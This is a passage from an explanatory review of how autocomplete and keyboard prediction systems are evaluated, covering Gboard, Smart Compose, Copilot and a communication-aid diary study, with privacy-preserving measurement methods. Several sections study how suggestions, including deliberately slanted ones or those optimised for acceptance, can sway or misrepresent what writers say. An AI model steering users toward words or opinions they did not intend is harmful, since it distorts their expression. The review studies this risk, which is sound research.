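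Slow typing makes suggestions more valuable, but it also makes mistakes take longer to fix. A user who wanted "bedroom" and got "backyard" would have to delete seven letters and type six to correct it one letter at a time. At the speed of the first eye-typing user tested by Cai and colleagues, those 13 keystrokes would take about 45 to 65 seconds, compared with six or seven seconds for someone tapping on a touchscreen. A person may reasonably leave the wrong word in and hope the listener works it out. *It's Complicated* adds that users may accept more long predictions as they get tired, so acceptance could rise just when they are least able to correct the system's mistakes.

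*I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account, based on one person's experience. The lead author, who has used a communication aid for over a decade, recorded 19,764 of his own messages over seven months and used them to train a language model. He then used its suggestions in daily conversation for three months and kept a diary.

He accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, and in 114 of those he accepted every word the system counted as offered. Weinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's output closely matched his intentions. But the figure covers only messages in which he accepted something, and the diary shows that he sometimes accepted phrases he had not intended to say.

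While he was describing a research project, for instance, the model suggested "and later analyzed the themes in the responses." He had not intended to say this, but it was accurate, so he accepted it. He wrote that in such moments the final message still felt like what he meant, which is good evidence that someone can endorse words they had not planned. On other days, the suggestions led him to familiar patterns and topics he had not meant to raise, and he felt they were narrowing what he said.

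Suggestions could also misrepresent him even when he did not accept them. He shows people his phone screen as he types, so they could read the grey suggested text and sometimes mistook it for his own words. The model also suggested text about his religious background where it was irrelevant, such as when he introduced himself at work.

Even in the first seven months, before the model existed, he changed how he wrote because he knew a model would learn from his messages. He swore less, avoided dark jokes, and once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. Personal training data can therefore leave out part of someone's voice before the system has made any suggestions.

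One researcher studying himself can't show how common these experiences are, and he types much faster than many users of communication aids. But interviews and diaries can show whether accepted words felt right, which acceptance counts don't measure. *It's Complicated* proposes that users review their logs, rating each assisted message for accuracy and for how much control they had over it. It also suggests checking whether a message achieved its purpose, such as getting the help the person had asked for.

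### Where does the slant come from?

The experiments with slanted suggestions are good evidence that a person can accept a suggestion that doesn't reflect what they thought or intended beforehand. Showing that training a system to maximise acceptance would give it a slant requires different evidence. Jakesch and colleagues told GPT-3 what to argue, so their experiment shows how a slanted system can affect writers, but not how an ordinary system might become slanted.

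Phrase suggestions can lean positive even when no one designs them to. Before their writing experiment, Arnold and colleagues trained an ordinary phrase model on equal numbers of restaurant reviews at each rating from one to five stars, then asked people to compare its suggestions with the words reviewers had actually written next. At the start of a sentence, people judged the suggestion more positive in 164 of 263 cases. Single-word suggestions showed no clear difference. The researchers suggest that even bad reviews often contain pleasant phrases or begin with something good.

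In their writing experiment, the deliberately positive suggestions were not clearly more positive than the ordinary model's, according to an automatic sentiment scorer. An ordinary keyboard might therefore make reviews more positive too. But the ordinary model was trained to predict likely text, not to maximize acceptance. The suggestions of pizza and Christmas also came at least partly from likelihood, since language models learn mainly by predicting text.

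Training for acceptance could create or strengthen a slant. In the desirability model, this could happen if people found one kind of opinion more appealing to accept. It could also happen because one opinion is more common. Suppose 60% of users hold opinion A and 40% hold opinion B, and everyone accepts 30% of suggestions that match their opinion and 15% of those that don't.

| What the system suggests | Overall acceptance rate |
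|---|---|
| Always A | 24% |
| Always B | 21% |
| Each user's own opinion | 30% |

Suppose 60% of users hold opinion A and 40% disagree. If the system can't tell users apart, training for acceptance would lead it to suggest A to everyone. If it can, it would suggest what each person already thinks, which would misrepresent users less but might make their opinions more extreme. Acceptance training could therefore strengthen or reduce a slant, depending partly on how much information the system has about the user.

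The figures are invented, and the question needs an experiment. Researchers could train one copy of a model on ordinary text and another on acceptances, and compare the opinions and sentiment in their suggestions. They could then assign the two copies to writers at random and compare the finished texts. Arnold, Chang and Kalai came closest to this when they trained on acceptances for restaurant reviews, but they examined word length and parts of speech, not sentiment.

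### Persuaded, indifferent or better expressed?

Even when a suggestion changed a message, the writer may have lost nothing, because the suggestion may have persuaded them. People change their minds when they hear a good argument, and it would be odd to call that a failure just because the argument came from autocomplete. The warnings' lack of effect fits this explanation, since someone convinced by an argument has no reason to abandon it on learning that its source was biased.

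Other findings fit less well with the idea that the suggested arguments persuade people. Similar arguments had less effect when presented as a list, and Jakesch and colleagues found that the assistant influenced posts from the first sentence rather than gradually as more arguments appeared. Williams-Ceci points out that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written.

A better test would give some writers strong arguments and others weak ones on the same side. If both changed opinions equally, good reasoning probably wouldn't explain the change. The researchers should also ask the writers for their opinions again some weeks later, after they have read the best arguments on both sides. Any views they still hold are more likely to be their own.

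The writers may also have had no strong opinion about social media. They were paid a small fee to write about it, and may have had no reason to resist either side. The larger effect among people who finished quickly is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

Researchers could test whether people accept suggestions out of indifference by asking them in advance how much each point matters to them, then checking whether suggestions changed only the unimportant ones. They could also raise the stakes by having people write under their own names to someone who will act on the message. After the task, they could let people replace an accepted argument with its opposite in one tap. Someone who doesn't care should be about as happy with either, whereas someone who accepted an argument they disagreed with to save effort should switch.

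Finally, the suggestion may have expressed the writer's view better than their own words would have. That seems to have happened when the communication-aid user described his research, and it is especially plausible for people writing in a second language.

A fairly simple experiment with restaurant reviews could test whether suggestions help people convey their opinions. People would rate each restaurant before writing, as in the experiment by Arnold and colleagues, but some would then write without suggestions. Readers would see only the review and guess how many stars the writer had given. If the guesses were more accurate for reviews written with suggestions, the suggestions had helped writers convey their opinions. If the guesses were less accurate and erred in the direction of the suggestions' slant, the suggestions had misrepresented those opinions, even if every writer was pleased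 with the review.

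## Live tests and usage logs

Participants in composition studies write because a researcher asked them to, whereas companies can observe millions of people writing for their own reasons. Companies can also compare two versions of their software by giving each to a random group of users. If the groups are large and only the software differs, a difference in behaviour is almost certainly due to the software.

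*Spatial model personalization in Gboard* (Sivek and Riley, 2022) describes how Google runs live tests of Gboard, its phone keyboard. Google draws a random sample of eligible Android users and randomly divides it into a large control group, which keeps the existing keyboard, and one or more groups that get a change. The groups run simultaneously for at least a week, and the app doesn't tell users which group they are in. In Sivek and Riley's tests, even the smallest group typed 90 million words, compared with about 18,000 in the caption experiment by Arnold and colleagues.

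### What Gboard counts

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, define five measures for these tests:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Picked rate | Suggestions picked / suggestions shown |
| Accuracy | Predictions that match the words finally entered / predictions made |
| Trigger rate | Words at which an inline suggestion appears / all words entered |
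| Words modified ratio | Words changed during typing or afterwards / all words entered |
| Words per minute | Words entered per minute |

Picked rate is the acceptance rate, and trigger rate is coverage. Accuracy is similar to exact match, but measured in live use. It counts a correct prediction even if the person ignored it and typed the word by hand.

Xu and colleagues used these measures to check whether stronger privacy protection made the keyboard worse. Gboard's models are trained by federated learning. In the version Google used at the time, each phone used its owner's text to calculate an adjustment to the model and sent only that adjustment to a server, which averaged the adjustments from thousands of phones. Differential privacy adds a mathematical guarantee that the finished model would be almost the same if any one person's data had been left out. To achieve this, training limits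 the size of each phone's contribution and adds random noise, which could make predictions worse.

The table shows how the private next-word models compared with the models they replaced. The changes appear to be relative.

| Language | Previous model | Picked rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Word counts | +8.28% | +12.49% |
| British English | Word counts | +3.26% | +7.72% |
| French | Word counts | +3.78% | +8.50% |
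| Italian | Word counts | +3.98% | +9.86% |
| European Portuguese | Word counts | +3.99% | +7.82% |
| US English | Neural network | −0.39% | +0.11% |
| Brazilian Portuguese | Neural network | +0.18% | +0.29% |
| Indian English | Neural network | +0.19% | +0.40% |

The large gains in the first five rows probably come from replacing a model based on counts of short word sequences with a neural network. The last three rows are a better test of how much the privacy guarantee reduces performance, because the previous model there was also a neural network, trained without the guarantee. The reduction seems to be close to zero.

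Accuracy improved more than picked rate in every language Xu and colleagues list. In US English, the new model was right slightly more often, but people picked its suggestions slightly less often. So people typed many of the additional correct words by hand, perhaps because the words were so short or common that looking up at the suggestions wasn't worth it.

The first federated Gboard model showed something similar. *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018) compares it with the older word-count model in live use:

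| | Word-count model | Federated model | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | 2.13% | 2.35% | +10% |
| Right word in the centre of the bar | 5.24% | 5.82% | +11% |
| Right word anywhere in the bar | 11.05% | 13.75% | +24% |

Clicks rose about as much as correct predictions did in the centre, where people are most likely to look, according to the paper. The new model's larger improvement in the side positions seems to have had little effect on clicks.

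The paper defines click-through rate as clicks divided by candidates proposed. If this counts all three candidates in the bar, a rate of 2.35% means people picked a word from about 7% of bars, or roughly half of those that contained the right word. If it counts each bar once, people picked the right word from about one in six of the bars that contained it. The eye-tracking studies also found that people typed words that were already suggested.

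These live figures are much lower than those from stored text. The federated model's top prediction was right 15.8% of the time on text saved on users' phones, compared with 5.82% in live use. The gap exists partly because people often open the keyboard without entering anything, which counts as a suggestion shown but never as a match.

Xu and colleagues also tested models that re-rank candidate words while someone is typing. In seven languages, the words modified ratio fell by 0.72% to 1.99%, and typing speed rose by 0.32% to 0.80%. For someone who types 35 words per minute, the largest speed gain would save about 14 seconds per 1,000 words. A laboratory study is unlikely to detect such a small effect, but the total time saved across all of Gboard's users is substantial.

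Trigger rate matters because developers can raise the acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. A new model for Spanish in Spain raised the trigger rate of Gboard's inline suggestions by 9.51%. If the picked rate stayed the same, people accepted and rejected 9.5% more suggestions.

Sivek and Riley preferred higher typing speed to fewer modified words when a setting involved a trade-off between them. That is a reasonable choice for a keyboard, but it gives less weight to modified words, the only one of the two measures that records people changing their text.

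### A billion characters a week

Smart Compose's personal model raised the click-through rate by about 6% and exact match by about 10%, so exact match again rose more. Chen and colleagues don't give the click-through rate itself, so it might have gone from 10% to 10.6% or from 30% to 31.8%.

They also say that Smart Compose saves users over a billion characters of typing each week. At 0.26 seconds per key, the phone estimate used earlier, that would be about 72,000 hours. Averaged over Gmail's 1.5 billion users at the time, it is less than one character per user per week, although many of those users would have written few emails or had no access to the feature.

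The total leaves out the time people spent reading suggestions, including the ones they rejected. It also grows with the number of users, so it could rise even if the suggestions got worse.

A further problem is that "saved" implies people would otherwise have typed the same characters. Suppose someone has typed "Look f" and means to write "Look forward to it", but accepts "orward to seeing you" instead. Gmail has supplied 20 characters, but the writer would have typed only 12 more, so counting all 20 as saved overstates the saving by eight. A randomised comparison of users with and without Smart Compose could measure the time saved per email directly, and would also show whether the emails got longer.

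### Three events that acceptance misreads

Suppose three people are writing emails on their phones. Each has typed "Look forward to", and the keyboard suggests "seeing you".

The first person accepts the suggestion, remembers that the meeting is a phone call, and changes the ending to "hearing from you". The second wanted to write "catching up" but accepts "seeing you" because it is close enough. The third ignores the suggestion, but it reminds them that nobody has chosen a meeting place, so they add a question about it.

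| | Accepted, then rewritten | Accepted as close enough | Rejected, but useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked rate | Success | Success | Failure |
| Accuracy | Failure, if later edits count | Success | Failure |
| Trigger rate | No information | No information | No information |
| Words modified ratio | Rises | No change | No change |
| Words per minute | Probably falls | Probably rises | May fall |

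Gboard's measures can detect only the first event. The words modified ratio counts the rewrite but doesn't distinguish it from a corrected typo or a reversed autocorrection. Sivek and Riley explain that the ratio includes cases where people decide that "an altogether different word would be better" and excludes mistakes they missed or chose not to fix.

Google's papers also describe this measure in slightly different ways. Xu and colleagues include changes to a word while it is being typed, and Sivek and Riley count only changes after it has been entered. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as capturing whether users modify Gboard's suggestions. A more useful figure for the first event would be the share of accepted words that people later changed. Xu and colleagues' results for next-word models include only picked rate and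 accuracy, and of these only accuracy could reveal a rewrite.

The second event counts as a success on every measure it affects. It may even raise typing speed, since accepting a nearly right phrase is faster than typing the right one. A live test would favour a new model that produced many more of these acceptances.

In the third event, the log instead makes the suggestion look less useful than it was. The effect on speed is also misleading, because the writer may have slowed down to think of something worth adding. This may not be rare, since over a fifth of participants in the email experiment by Buschek and colleagues mentioned inspiration in their comments.

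### The text that researchers can't see

Reading the messages would help to tell these events apart, but the people who build these products generally can't read them. No one on Chen and colleagues' Smart Compose project could look at the emails. In Sivek and Riley's study, typed words and touch positions never left the phone, and the logs recorded details such as event type, language and timing. The phone stored the touches in a partly scrambled order so that someone holding it could not reconstruct the text.

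Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) say in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* that engineers could access a model only after the server had averaged the contributions from many phones. For the 2018 comparison, Google trained one model on 7.5 billion anonymised sentences from keyboard users who had agreed to share their text. These were snippets averaging about four words, too short to show whether a message no longer made its point.

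These restrictions are justified because a keyboard has access to much of what a person types, including things they would tell only one other person. Keeping the text on the phone may not be enough to protect it, which is why formal guarantees such as differential privacy matter. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, showed that an attack on the federated training of Gboard's next-word model could recover the words people had typed, and often their order.

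The protection makes content drift, a gradual change in what people say, very hard to observe. In earlier experiments, people who had suggestions wrote shorter captions and more similar essays. A live test already has the random groups needed to look for such effects among millions of people, but researchers can't compare what the groups wrote.

Most live tests also compare two models that both make suggestions. Even with access to the text, such a test could show which model changes people's writing more, but not how far either moves it from what they would write unaided. Measuring that would require a group with suggestions turned off. Sivek and Riley say they could not turn off autocorrect for a comparison because typing would get so much worse that it would harm users. Hiding word suggestions for a week would probably do much less harm, since they save most people little time in copying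 experiments.

### Measuring on the phone

Because the phone has the text, it could calculate the length of each message, the share of accepted words that remain in the final version, and the share of words that the keyboard would have predicted, a measure Arnold and colleagues used for captions. Google would receive only an average for each group.

Much of the technology for measuring what people type without collecting their text already exists. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes a Google system that summarises reports from many devices as averages and similar statistics. To test the 2018 keyboard model, phones compared stored predictions with what their owners had typed. *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2019) describes a way to learn which new words people are typing while their text stays on their phones. This method already measures content, though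 its purpose was to improve the keyboard's vocabulary.

Privacy noise would hardly affect averages of this kind. For a share between 0 and 1, a standard method adds noise with a typical size of:

noise = 1 / (number of phones × ε)

The privacy setting, ε, is stricter at smaller values. With 3.5 million phones in a group and ε set to 1, the noise is about 0.0000003. In the caption experiment, constant suggestions raised the share of predictable words by 6 percentage points, or 0.06, about 200,000 times the noise. Ordinary differences between people would add more error than the noise, but too little to hide the effect. If the share varied between users with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the margin of error for the difference between two such groups would be about 0.015 points. But each additional measure uses up some of the privacy guarantee, so researchers would have to choose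 a few in advance.

Google's newest system may allow more detailed comparisons. According to Daly and colleagues, phones upload encrypted text that only pre-approved programs can decrypt, inside a part of a server that the operator can't look into. The programs are public, so outsiders can check what they do with the text. Google has used the system mainly to train models, but it can run other programs, and one could compare the content of messages from two groups. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known security limitations.

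These measures could show that suggestions had changed what people write, but not whether people welcomed the change. The keyboard could occasionally show volunteers a question, just after they send a message, about whether an accepted phrase was what they had meant, and send back the answer without the phrase. Volunteers would tire of the question quickly, and some would say yes out of habit, but even a rough comparison of the answers for two models would be more informative than their picked rates.

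### Counting the characters people keep

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by Microsoft teams that work on the coding assistant, describes a partial remedy used in code completion that doesn't require asking users questions. The measure, called accepted and retained characters, counts how many of the characters each user accepted are still in the code after 30 seconds and after five minutes.

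The teams wanted to replace two models with one. They tested the new model alone, then again after changing how the editor displays suggestions. For example, the editor no longer brought back a suggestion that the programmer had ignored.

| Change per user | New model alone | New model and changed editor |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | +2.9% | +4.4% |
| Characters kept after 30 seconds | −13.3% | −3.3% |
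| Characters kept after 5 minutes | −11.6% | −2.4% |
| Suggestions dismissed | +12.2% | −10.1% |

Neither change in accepted suggestions is statistically significant, so a team that counted only acceptances would have found nothing wrong with the new model alone. Retained characters revealed a clear loss. After the changes to the editor, the remaining loss was small enough to be chance. (The changes in dismissals are only just significant, and would not be after a correction for the number of measures tested.)

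A lower count could mean that programmers deleted more of what they accepted or that they accepted shorter suggestions. According to the paper, longer suggestions can raise the count even if people keep the same share of the text. Suppose people accept 100 suggestions from each of two email systems. The first system's suggestions are 20 characters long and people keep 90% of the text, which leaves 1,800 characters. The second system's are 30 characters long and people keep 70%, which leaves 2,100. The second system scores higher, although its users deleted 900 characters instead of 200. Reporting the share of characters kept alongside the total would reveal this difference in deletions.

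In email, counting retained characters would correct the first of the three misread events. The suggestion "seeing you", which the writer replaced with "hearing from you", would no longer count as a success, or would count only for the few letters that survived. Checking when the writer presses send would be better than checking after a fixed time, because a text message may be sent within seconds and a long email can take an hour to write. The mail program or keyboard could count the characters and report only the total.

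The measure would not help with the other two. The writer who settled for "seeing you" sends it, and the phrase counts as fully retained. The measure works better for code, because a nearly right line may break the program, and the programmer then has to change it. A nearly right phrase in an email causes no such trouble, and it can't be edited once the email is sent. An idea prompted by a rejected suggestion would still not be counted, since the suggestion produced no accepted characters.

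### Gboard, Gmail and Apple's keyboard in late 2026

Of these three products, Gboard has the newest figures. In September 2026, Daly and colleagues reported that Google was using the encrypted-upload system in production to train Gboard's models. For each word, the keyboard uses a language model first to generate candidates and then to re-rank them, for autocorrect, word completion and next-word prediction. The models trained through encrypted uploads so far have at most 10 million parameters, making them at least 700 times smaller than Mistral-7B, which Mishra and colleagues found too slow for live chat suggestions on their hardware. Gboard has even less time to respond, because people expect a response within about 20 milliseconds of touching a key.

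The new system also learns from more people. When Google trained a Japanese model the old way, only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed over 38 days, and phones that were available more often were more likely to be chosen. The new system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and weighted them equally. This should make the model less biased towards people whose phones are often idle and charging, though it still learns to predict what is common among all contributors.

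Daly and colleagues tested an English model from the new system live, with 3.5 million devices in each group. Its privacy guarantee was three times as strong as the existing model's by the usual measure, and training took three weeks instead of two months. They report a neutral effect on words per minute and the words modified ratio, but give no figures. This is good evidence that better privacy need not slow typing or lead to more corrections. Neither measure would have changed if the new model had led people to accept different phrases that were close enough to what they meant.

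The Gmail measures described here date from 2019, when Smart Compose combined an LSTM with a small personal model and Chen and colleagues reported click-through rate, exact match and characters saved. Language models have changed a lot since then, so those details are a poor guide to what Gmail runs today. The information on Apple is also old: Daly and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on Apple's federated learning system, which led to models for its QuickType keyboard, but that doesn't establish which model the keyboard uses now or how Apple evaluates it.
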